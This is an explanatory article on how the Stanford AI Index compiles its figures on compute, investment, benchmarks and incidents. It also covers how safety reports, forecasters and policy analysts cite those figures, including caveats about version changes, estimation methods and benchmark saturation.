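# The Stanford AI Index as a source in AI safety, forecasting and risk arguments

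## What is the AI Index, and where do its figures come from?

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The first edition appeared in November 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. The ninth has nine chapters and more than 400 pages, on subjects ranging from hospital software to school policy. People who argue about the dangers of AI or try to forecast its progress mostly use a small part of the report, the figures on computing power, test scores, investment and harmful incidents. The AI Index team took most of those figures from other organisations, and what a figure can support in an argument depends on how the original organisation collected it.

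### Origin and governance

The AI Index began as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Stanford launched in December 2014. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed AI100 to convene a panel of experts about every five years, for at least a century, to assess the field and its effects on society. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) present the AI Index as a complement to the panels, a yearly report that would track the volume of activity in the field, technical progress and the impact on society. The Index was later housed at HAI, and Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2021) called it "an independent initiative" there in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*.

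The stated purpose has changed little. In *Inside the AI Index* (2026), published with the ninth edition on 13 April 2026, Stanford HAI recalls the project as an attempt to bring "rigor and transparency" to the subject. In the introduction to the edition itself, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the editors point out that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the data about it, and they offer the AI Index as a neutral and independent alternative.

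That claim needs checking, because some of those organisations have people on the steering committee. The 2026 committee has eighteen members, most of them academics. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google and Terah Lyons at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Juan Carlos Niebles is affiliated with both Stanford and Salesforce, and Yoav Shoham with both Stanford and the AI developer AI21 Labs. Clark, Manyika, Shoham and Lyons were all on the committee by 2018, so much the same group has been involved with the AI Index for most of its existence.

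Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a third-party summary of the ninth edition, lists the Index's supporting partners as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the IT company Infosys, and Quid, a data company that also supplies the investment figures.

The editors still criticize the companies concerned. They name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose the size of their models or how much training data they used. A committee member would also find it hard to distort a figure that an outside body publishes openly, though the choice of topics and the emphasis in the text are harder for an outsider to check. But companies can influence the AI Index much more directly through the test scores they report for their own models than through a committee seat.

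### The upstream sources

Figures on models and computing power come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on the inputs to AI. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer used to train one model. Compute capacity is the processing power of all installed AI chips, which Epoch measures in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. The ninth edition reports a capacity of about 17.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch inferred this total from revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and Stanford HAI cautions in a footnote that the series reflects broad trends, not exact counts. Coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for the other designers, so a little of the later growth may come from counting more designers' chips.

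The AI Index's investment figures come from Quid. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), the fourth chapter of the ninth edition, defines "corporate investment" as the sum of mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. "Private investment" covers only the financing of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The two totals are easy to confuse when quoting them. In 2025, corporate investment was $582 billion and private investment was $345 billion.

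Quid takes company data from the commercial database Capital IQ and fills the gaps from another, Crunchbase. To find AI companies, it searches business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The totals therefore measure investment in companies that describe themselves in those terms, whether or not they spend the money on AI. The amount is unknown for 324 of the 5,505 private deals in 2025. Chinese state money is a bigger omission. Government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that comparisons of private investment alone probably understate what China spends. For AI companies' revenue and compute spending, the chapter again uses data from Epoch.

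A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The AI Index team ran none of the headline benchmarks itself. It gathered the scores from leaderboards, public repositories, and developers' own papers, blog posts and product announcements. According to the appendix, the AI Index "operates under the assumption that the scores reported by companies are accurate", though the co-chairs write in their opening message that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. A benchmark score in the AI Index is therefore only as reliable as its original source, which may be an independent leaderboard or a developer's product announcement.

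Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter of the AI Index, relies mainly on the AI Incident Database for its data on harms. The database is a public repository of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The chapter's second source is a monitor run by the OECD.

The company surveys come from the consulting firm McKinsey. The main survey ran online from 25 June to 29 July 2025 and drew 1,993 participants in 105 countries, whose answers McKinsey weighted by each country's share of world economic output. The ninth edition's statement that 88% of organisations use AI is based on this survey. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so the 88% figure is a poor estimate of AI use in a typical small firm. McKinsey and the AI Index also jointly ran a survey on responsible AI practices, which had no respondents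 from China.

The team also produces some of its own estimates, including the analyses of publications and patents and the carbon emissions from training. Even these often start from someone else's data. For emissions, the team took the number of chips and the training time from Epoch or the developer's technical paper, multiplied them, and entered the result into a public calculator along with the cloud provider and region. It guessed the region from where the developer's team is based. Where a developer had used H100 chips, the team substituted the older A100. This procedure is far too rough to justify the precision of a figure such as the 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent for training xAI's Grok 4.

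### How a figure for training compute comes about

The chain for training compute matters most to arguments about the pace of AI, and Epoch documents it well enough to follow from end to end.

It starts with a choice of models. Epoch's database held 3,545 of them on 13 June 2026, and the AI Index uses only the ones that Epoch marks as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the documentation page on this choice, has six ways to qualify:

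- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- the judgement of Epoch's staff that the model is as notable as the rest.

The citation threshold has evidently changed. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the dataset's own page, still uses 1,000, and so does *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), an April forecast that uses the same data.

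The selection criteria skew the list towards models that took a lot of compute to train, because a model can qualify on cost alone. Average training compute on the list will therefore be well above the average for AI models in general. The criteria also affect the finding that industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. Few university groups can spend a million dollars on a training run or attract a million users a month, so they have fewer ways onto the list. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the dataset is manually curated and is not a census.

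Epoch next records a training compute figure for each model. If the developer has published one, Epoch uses it. If not, Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out three ways to estimate it.

One method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed that training runs reach in practice, typically 30 to 50%. OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Assuming the chip ran at 30% of its peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, training took about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

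Another way is to count the operations from the design of the model, and Epoch prefers this when the details allow it, because it needs no guess about utilisation. Running one piece of data forward through a standard network takes about two operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust them, takes about twice as many again. That makes six, so for a language model:

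training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

where an example is a token, a word or a piece of one.

Both methods need facts that the leading developers have stopped publishing, so Epoch estimates those developers' training compute from benchmark scores instead. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are known. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the score of a model whose compute is unknown. It checks the results by leaving out some of the data, and combines them with whatever else it knows about the developer's resources. For leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or better.

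This is a sensible way to get a rough estimate of compute, but using that estimate to explain the scores is circular. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and, thanks to better methods, reaches a score that usually takes 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate from the curve would be 3 × 10²⁵. If the model's score is then plotted against that estimate, the point falls on the curve because the estimate came from the curve. A few dozen such points would make compute look like an excellent predictor of performance without adding any evidence that it is one. They would also hide the developer's better methods, since the procedure counts every gain in efficiency as extra compute. Averaging over many benchmarks makes the effect less obvious but does not remove it.

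Epoch AI says analysts should exclude these estimates from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute, and its data file records each estimate's method so that they can. The AI Index's footnote describes the benchmark method but omits that warning. Epoch's file is therefore a more suitable source than the AI Index's chart for comparing compute with capability.

Epoch also grades its confidence in each record. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of about 31, each as a 90% interval. OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the speculative group because Epoch had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ operations, the interval runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. Errors of that size matter little over a long trend, in which compute rises by many orders of magnitude, but they can make comparisons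 between two recent models from secretive companies unreliable. Stanford HAI acknowledges a similar problem in comparing the United States and China. Its charts show American models using more compute, but it cannot fully substantiate the recent comparison because the American developers have not reported their figures.

### Two versions of one edition

The figures also depend on when the AI Index team copies Epoch's data. Epoch adds prominent models within days or weeks of release, but obscure ones can take months, so the count for the most recent year keeps rising after the year has ended. For this reason, the ninth edition exists in at least two versions. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a copy of the first chapter from April, uses Epoch's data as of 12 February 2026. The current PDF of the full report uses a snapshot from 22 April, nine days after the original release.

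| Notable models of 2025 | April copy | Current PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 95 | 102 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Released without training code | 80 (84%) | 81 (79%) |
| Training code open source | 4 | 4 |
| Status of training code unknown | 11 | 17 |

People often cite the share of models without training code in arguments about transparency, and the earlier pair of numbers is still in circulation; a summary from Fudan University, for example, gives 80 of 95. The lower percentage in the later version does not reflect greater openness among developers. Epoch added a net seven models, and the "unknown" row grew by six. Among models whose status is known, the share without code is 95% in both versions (80 of 84, then 81 of 85).

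The update also left some of the text out of date. The chapter's overview still states that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. That matches the April copy, whose chart of models by type of access shows 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, but the same chart in the current PDF shows 98 and 102. (Totals in that chart can differ slightly from those elsewhere in the chapter because Epoch has not classified every model by access.) The update also corrected at least one error. In the April copy, a year of water use for answering GPT-4o queries could exceed the drinking needs of 12 million people, and the current PDF changes this to 1.2 million.

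A citation of the AI Index should name the edition, the version and the upstream source. For the training-code figure, these are the 2026 edition, the PDF with the snapshot of 22 April, and Epoch AI. A citation for a model's training compute should also include the estimation method and the confidence grade. The report has also been on the preprint server arXiv since June 2026. A specific version is easier to cite from arXiv, which keeps earlier versions when authors upload a new one.

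## Which safety reports and forecasters use it, and for what?

In the introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the editors say that The New York Times, Bloomberg and The Guardian have cited the AI Index, that hundreds of academic papers refer to it, and that policymakers and government agencies use it. They also say that their team has briefed companies such as IBM and Wells Fargo. The report is clearly well known, but we can learn what people use it for only from the citations themselves.

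### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the best place to look because it is the closest thing the field has to an official review of the evidence. Governments asked for it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January with contributions from 96 experts.

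Its reference list has at least three entries for the AI Index. One is for the 2023 edition and two are for the 2024 edition, which the writers seem to have entered twice by accident. The entries support four claims:

- AI talent moves from other countries to those where the industry is already concentrated (2023 edition);
- universities in the UK, the United States and Canada offer the vast majority of AI courses taught in English (2024 edition);
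- India and Malaysia, among others, are offering more AI courses than before (2024 edition);
- the estimated cost of training AI models has risen sharply (2024 edition).

The first three claims are in a section on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, and the fourth is in a section on market concentration. Bengio's team numbered their references in the order they first cited them, and the AI Index entries are numbers 720, 730 and 731, so none of them can support anything in the earlier parts of the report, which deal with AI capabilities, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The team used these editions for facts about economics and education.

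The talent claim has aged the most. The writers took it from the 2023 edition, although they also had the 2024 one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States still has more AI talent than any other country but is attracting new talent at the lowest rate in over a decade. The claim may well hold, since talent is still arriving, but it needs a newer citation.

The training-cost chart covers ten models, from the original Transformer of 2017, the network design behind today's language models, at $930, to Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, at $191.4 million. Bengio uses the chart to support a statement that developing state-of-the-art general-purpose AI often costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart is good evidence that costs rose steeply, but rather poor evidence that they often reach that level, because only one of the ten models cost more than $100 million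 and the next most expensive cost about $78 million. The statement also covers staff and data, which may explain some of the difference.

A summary box in the same edition also puts the US share of notable general-purpose models in 2023 at 56%. The figure may come from either Epoch or the AI Index, since both use the term "notable", but the box gives no reference, so it cannot be counted as a use of the AI Index.

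For computing power and capabilities, the writers mostly cited other organisations directly. These include Epoch, the OECD and METR, a research group that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own. The table counts entries in the 2025 reference list that name each organisation or link to its site, so the true totals may be higher.

| Organisation | Entries (at least) | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
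| Epoch AI | 9 | Training compute, hardware, notable models, algorithmic progress, limits to further scaling, automation of AI research |
| METR | 3 | Evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and METR's testing methods |
| OECD | 3 | AI incidents, AI in science, data governance and privacy |
| AI Index | 3 | Talent, university courses, training costs |

One of the nine Epoch entries is the dataset of notable models, which the AI Index team also uses. Writers who can open that dataset have little reason to quote the Index's yearly copy of it.

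The AI Index comes out only once a year, which is another reason for safety reports to use other sources. Bengio's team stopped writing on 5 December 2024, when the newest AI Index was already more than half a year old. Before their report came out in January, OpenAI shared the first test results for its o3 model. The results were so much better than earlier scores that Bengio added a note with a new chart, which no annual publication could have supplied in time. The chart used data from Epoch, OpenAI, Anthropic and the creators of the tests.

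The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published in February 2026 and has a narrower scope, concentrating on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its chapter on systemic risks has only two sections, on labour markets and human autonomy. It omits the first edition's sections on the research gap and market concentration, which contained the AI Index figures. The new edition also has more specific scenarios and forecasts, which Bengio's foreword credits to new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and collects predictions from experts.

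### Shared authors and shared data

The AI Index has a closer connection to the 2026 safety report through people who worked on both. Nestor Maslej, first author of the AI Index in 2023 and 2024, was one of the report's four core writers. Raymond Perrault and James Manyika, co-authors of both those editions, were among the report's roughly seventy informal reviewers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was in the writing group of both safety reports, though sharing a university with the AI Index is a much weaker tie than Maslej's.

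None of this is suspicious. Few people compile statistics on AI for a living, and a review of the evidence would be worse without them. Their influence was limited because the writing team decided which of the reviewers' comments to adopt, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations also gave technical feedback.

The shared data sources are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat the two publications as independent evidence. Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch were in the 2025 writing group, and Ho was in the 2026 group too. The 2025 reference list also includes the OECD's incident monitor, another of the AI Index's sources. If both publications give the same figure for the growth of training compute, it may come from a single Epoch estimate.

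A little statistics makes the point more exact. Suppose that two estimates are equally good, that the error in each has variance σ², and that the correlation between the errors is ρ. The average of the two then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the second estimate halves the variance, but if the second estimate is a copy of the first, ρ is 1 and it adds no information. The safety report's training-cost chart uses the AI Index's numbers, so citing both publications for the cost of Gemini Ultra would count one estimate twice.

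When a second team reviews the available data and chooses to rely on Epoch, its choice is some evidence that Epoch's work is sound, though the evidence would be stronger if nobody from Epoch had been on the team. The two publications can also interpret the same number differently, so if they agree on what it means, that is information beyond their agreement on the number.

A reader's impression of how far AI has spread among businesses can depend greatly on which survey they see. Bengio cites a survey of US businesses in which about 18% of firms in the information sector reported using AI, but only 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The 2026 AI Index, relying on McKinsey, puts adoption at 88% of organisations. Both results could be correct, because the surveys are from different years and cover different populations.

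### A forecasting question that depends on the AI Index

Forecasters also use the AI Index to settle forecasting questions. Each question needs a source that everyone accepts in advance, and a free annual report with a fixed set of charts is convenient for this.

For example, Good Judgment Open, a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored for accuracy, used the AI Index in its question *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed $300 billion* (2023). The question opened on 24 January 2023 as part of a private workshop. Its background text gave the Index's 2021 total of $176.47 billion as a starting point, so reaching $300 billion would have required a rise of 70% in two years, or about 30% a year.

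The organisers planned to close forecasting on 31 December 2023 and wait for the 2024 edition, which they expected in March. By the end, 81 people had made 353 forecasts. The crowd's final probability for "Yes" was 23.85%, and the answer was "No".

The most important words in the question are "as first published", because without them the answer could depend on when someone looked up the total. Suppose the 2024 edition had put the total at $295 billion, and the next edition had raised it to $303 billion because the data company had since learned the size of some deals. The answer would have stayed "No", but under a looser wording a forecaster could have argued for "Yes" a year later.

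A revision of less than 3% would have made the squared error of the crowd's final forecast about ten times larger. Forecasting sites commonly use a version of the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The crowd's final forecast has a squared error of 0.2385², or 0.057, if the answer is "No", and 0.7615², or 0.58, if the answer is "Yes".

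Revisions of that kind do happen. In the April copy of the 2026 AI Index, the United States had 50 notable models for 2025; in the current PDF, it has 59. A hypothetical question about whether the figure would exceed 55 would have had opposite answers depending on the version used. Even if the question specified the figure "as first published", the organisers would have to keep a copy of the first version, because both files carry the same title and year.

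The investment question could mislead forecasters in two other ways. Corporate investment includes mergers and acquisitions, so a single very large takeover could push the total over the question's threshold even if the amount start-ups raised did not change. The background text also links to an inflation-adjusted series from Our World in Data. Anyone who extended that series to 2023 without undoing the adjustment would have been forecasting a slightly different figure from the one in the AI Index.

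The question's threshold was in dollars, so it could test forecasts of spending but had little to do with what AI systems would be able to do. Forecasters interested in capabilities have sources that change during the year and are therefore better suited to a question that closes in six months. These include Epoch's estimates of the largest training runs, METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and public leaderboards for difficult benchmarks.

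### Comparisons of the United States and China

Policy analysts often use the AI Index to compare the United States with China. The comparison matters for safety because opponents of slowing AI development often argue that China would catch up, and how strong that argument is depends partly on the size of the American lead.

Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the 2025 edition of the AI Index to report that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of 11.7 to 1. They put these figures under a heading about American dominance of global AI investment, and the item does not mention Chinese state money.

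A year later, the gap in the AI Index was even wider. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reported a ratio of 23 to 1 from the ninth edition, but also included the editors' warning that private investment "likely understates" what China spends.

Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2000 to 2023, the estimated $184 billion from Chinese government guidance funds comes to about $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's private total for 2024 would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 11.7 to about 6.4. If the funds had spent all of it in the last ten of those years, the ratio would be about 4. Both results are too rough to be proper estimates, since the calculation leaves out American public spending and may count some Chinese deals twice. The US still leads in both cases, but the ratio falls by a factor of two or three. The AI Index's figures are therefore enough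 for an argument that depends only on the American lead, but an argument that depends on the ratio also requires a separate estimate of state spending.

AEI also took a figure on prices from the 2025 edition. The cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which was behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. AEI's analysts call this a 280-fold reduction in 18 months, but the two dates are 23 months apart. That means prices fell by a factor of about 19 a year, rather than the 43 implied by an 18-month period. Both rates are very fast, but a forecaster who extended the 18-month rate for two more years would overstate the further fall in price about fivefold.

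## What do its figures say about the pace of AI progress?

The first takeaway in the 2026 edition is that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. Some of the evidence Stanford HAI lists for this, such as the use of AI by 88% of organisations and four in five university students, measures adoption rather than capability. Most of the rest is benchmark scores.

The AI Index has plenty of evidence that AI capability has not levelled off, but rather little that it is accelerating. Better results than a year ago are enough to show continued progress. Acceleration means that the latest improvement is larger than the one before. Showing that takes at least three measurements, on a scale where a one-point gain represents the same improvement near the top as near the bottom.

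### Computing power

Global compute capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022 and reached 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The doubling time is

12 × ln 2 / ln 3.3 ≈ 12 × 0.693 / 1.194 ≈ 7 months

The quarterly totals in the same chart add some detail. The last two columns here follow from the first.

| End of year | Capacity (million H100 equivalents) | Added during the year | Growth factor |
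|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | |
| 2023 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 5.6 |
| 2024 | 6.88 | 5.31 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 17.07 | 10.19 | 2.5 |

The industry added more chips each year, but the growth factor fell. It averaged 3.9 over the three years, and the totals give 3.3 only for the two years from the end of 2023.

The slowdown in 2025 is probably smaller than it looks, because the data for the last quarter seem incomplete. The combined capacity of every designer except Nvidia drops from 5.88 to 5.69 million between the third and fourth quarters, though a running total should not fall. If the fourth quarter had matched the third, the factor for 2025 would have been about 3.0. The factor for 2024 is somewhat too high, since Epoch's coverage of several designers began only that year. Capacity is still growing extremely fast, but these figures don't show the growth rate rising.

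The chapter's overview gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year for the world's whole stock of AI chips, which companies also use for experiments and for answering users' queries. It calls this stock "the computing power behind these models", meaning the notable ones, so a reader could easily make the more serious mistake of taking the figure for growth in the training compute of a single model. A developer that trains its best model each year on 100,000 H100s for 100 days uses the same training compute every time, even if the world's stock triples. Another developer could raise its training compute tenfold in that year by giving one training run a much larger share of its chips. A forecast about single models should therefore start from Epoch's model-by-model estimates.

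More computing power also does not translate directly into capability. Stanford HAI says that Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, performs comparably on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion. This supports the idea that better data can partly make up for smaller size, although "comparable" is generous. On the 2025 AIME, a US school mathematics contest, the chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, so the smaller model made three times as many errors.

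### Investment

American AI companies received $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, while Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI. The worldwide total rose by 127.5% in a year to $344.7 billion.

The private investment figure leaves out what large companies spend from their own revenue, so a data centre Google builds for itself isn't counted. It also leaves out much of the money from Chinese government guidance funds, which aim both to earn a return and to serve the government's priorities. These funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, about a fifth of it in AI companies.

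Even a complete total of AI investment would measure effort and expectations rather than progress. Investors pay for what they think a company will be worth, so funding rises with their hopes, whether or not they are right. Doubled investment is also compatible with any pace of progress. If each improvement costs as much as the last, doubling investment might double the pace, but if each costs twice as much as the last, the pace stays the same.

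The comparison with China shows how loosely money and results can be related. On the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, models get ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the second chapter of the AI Index, calls this a lead of 2.7%. That percentage means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. The usual formula for chess ratings is more informative:

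expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, although American companies received 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025.

### What happened on SWE-bench Verified

The takeaway's main example of rapid progress is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model receives a codebase and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The AI Index reports that performance rose from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline in a year. To put different benchmarks on one chart, it divides the best model's score by the human score, so 100% means the model matches human performance.

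The chapter's sentence on the result gives the two percentages without repeating that they are relative to human performance. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reported a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent" on the benchmark and did not mention the human baseline. Someone who read only that article would likely conclude that models now solve almost every problem in the benchmark.

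The best models were still failing about 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4.5 Opus leads the chapter's own February 2026 leaderboard, on which every model uses the same supporting software, with 76.8%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best result at 80.9%. If a score of 77 to 81% is close to 100% of the human baseline, the baseline must also be near 77 to 81%. The earlier figure of 60% then corresponds to a raw score of 46 to 49%, so the gain is a little over 30 percentage points, rather than the 40 implied by the headline.

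The 60% starting point is also doubtful. The 2025 edition of the AI Index gave the best raw score for 2024 as 71.7%, which OpenAI had announced for its o3 model. A baseline can't exceed 100%, so 60% of a baseline is a raw score of at most 60%, and the two editions must be using different results for the same year. Probably one used OpenAI's announcement and the other used a public leaderboard. Measured from 71.7%, the gain in 2025 was less than ten points.

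### Ceilings, flawed tests and memorised answers

Other benchmarks in the chapter also show large gains.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Best score in the 2026 edition | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (tasks on a real computer) | about 12% | 66.3% | about 72% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) | |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | under 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) | |
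| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | near 0% (2024) | 31.3% (2025) | |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.7% (late 2024) | 93.0% (2025) | 81.2% |

The baselines are not all equally demanding. Computer science students set the one for OSWorld, and subject experts the one for GPQA.

The table is good evidence against a plateau. It cannot show acceleration, because it has only two scores for each benchmark, and even a third would not be enough without accounting for how scores relate to ability. Suppose that a model's ability, a, rises by the same amount every year, and that its score follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). As a goes from −2 to 3 in steps of one, the scores are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gains are 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Someone who saw only the first three scores would report acceleration, and someone who saw only the last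 three would report a plateau, although ability rose at a constant pace.

OSWorld scores rose from 12% to 66%, through the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. GPQA scores are near the top, where the curve flattens. They rose by only five points, but this reduced the share of wrong answers from 12.3% to 7.0%, a drop of more than 40%. Once the best models all score in the high nineties, a benchmark can no longer measure further progress.

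The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. If none of the flawed problems could be solved legitimately, the highest possible score without cheating would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that, which may be why the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit.

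Contamination instead raises scores, because a model that saw a benchmark's questions or answers in its training data can partly rely on memory. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work, and stopped reporting scores on it.

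OpenAI had something to gain from retiring a test that a rival's model led, but it had also created this version of the test, and the criticism has outside support. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it publishes its own results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though its earlier estimate of the error rate was only 5 to 10%. The page also records a February 2026 upgrade to the software models use to work on the problems. Key models scored significantly higher when Epoch re-ran them with it, so part of a rising trend can come from better tools for the same models.

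OpenAI published its assessment of SWE-bench Verified on 23 February, seven weeks before the ninth edition of the AI Index came out with that benchmark in its first takeaway. Stanford HAI discusses saturation, contamination and badly made benchmarks at some length in the chapter, but included little of that caution in the takeaway.

The chapter claims that up to 42% of the questions in widely used tests are invalid, citing a screening method by Truong and colleagues, but this figure appears to be an error. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that prove to be invalid, not the share of the whole test. Forty-two out of 50 is 84%, exactly the method's best reported precision, so the 42 is probably a number of questions rather than a percentage. The figure needs checking against the original paper before anyone uses it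 in an argument about benchmark quality.

### Is progress accelerating?

The Arena offers a better test of acceleration than any of these benchmarks, because its ratings have no ceiling and the chapter gives them for several dates. The top model had 1,322 points in May 2023, when the chart begins, the top American model had 1,405 in February 2025, and the top model had 1,503 in March 2026. The first gain was 83 points in 21 months, or about 4 a month, and the second was 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 a month.

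This is what acceleration would look like, and it is the best support in the chapter for the headline. But it is only three points from one website, where people vote for the answer they like and may not check whether it is correct. Research by Singh and colleagues, which the chapter cites, also suggests that companies can raise their ratings by adapting models to the platform.

Two other indicators, the number of notable models and reported parameter counts, are not good measures of capability. The number of notable models seemed to fall in 2025 while benchmark scores rose. Epoch's later data removed that fall, but the counts for 2024 and 2025 are both still below the 2023 count of 119. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, mostly because the leading developers stopped publishing them.

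Over longer periods the differences are even larger. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that the output of AI patents and publications doubles about every ten years (7% growth a year) and computing resources about every two (41%). The AI Index's seven-month doubling is faster still because it counts all installed AI chips during a construction boom, so it is not a reliable guide to earlier growth or to the normal rate. Douglas and Verstyuk also found that many measures of AI progress had grown at roughly constant rates for long periods. Growth at a constant rate produces larger absolute gains every year, which may be all that some people mean by "accelerating".

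### How quickly the figures go out of date

The benchmark scores in the ninth edition date from early 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, came out in March, too late for the chapter, which covers its predecessor. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, reported that people could solve every puzzle and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which means that nearly all of the rise in scores happened between two annual editions of the Index.

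FrontierMath is a worse case because the AI Index does cover it. The chapter reports a score of 31.3% on the hardest tier and says the benchmark's design should keep it difficult. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, and Epoch had declared it saturated. A writer who cited the AI Index in October to show that models fail about two-thirds of such problems would have been very wrong.

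### What the trends imply

Many people expect transformative AI within a few years because of trends like these. By transformative AI they mean AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that computing power and investment are growing fast, that capability has risen with them, and that a few more years of this would produce systems able to do most intellectual work, including AI research. Their best evidence is the benchmark gains, especially on tests that experts designed to stay difficult. The investment totals don't measure capability, and the 3.3 figure doesn't measure growth in a single model's training compute.

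Computing power cannot keep growing 3.3-fold a year for very long. Five more years at that rate would multiply computing capacity by about 390. AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the best chips have become about ten times more efficient in a decade, or roughly 3.2 times in five years. If efficiency keeps improving at that pace, the data centres would need about 3,600 gigawatts, around as much electricity as the whole world now generates on average. Growth in computing capacity will have to slow before then, so a forecast of transformative AI in the 2030s has to rely on better methods or on what AI can do by the time the slowdown comes.

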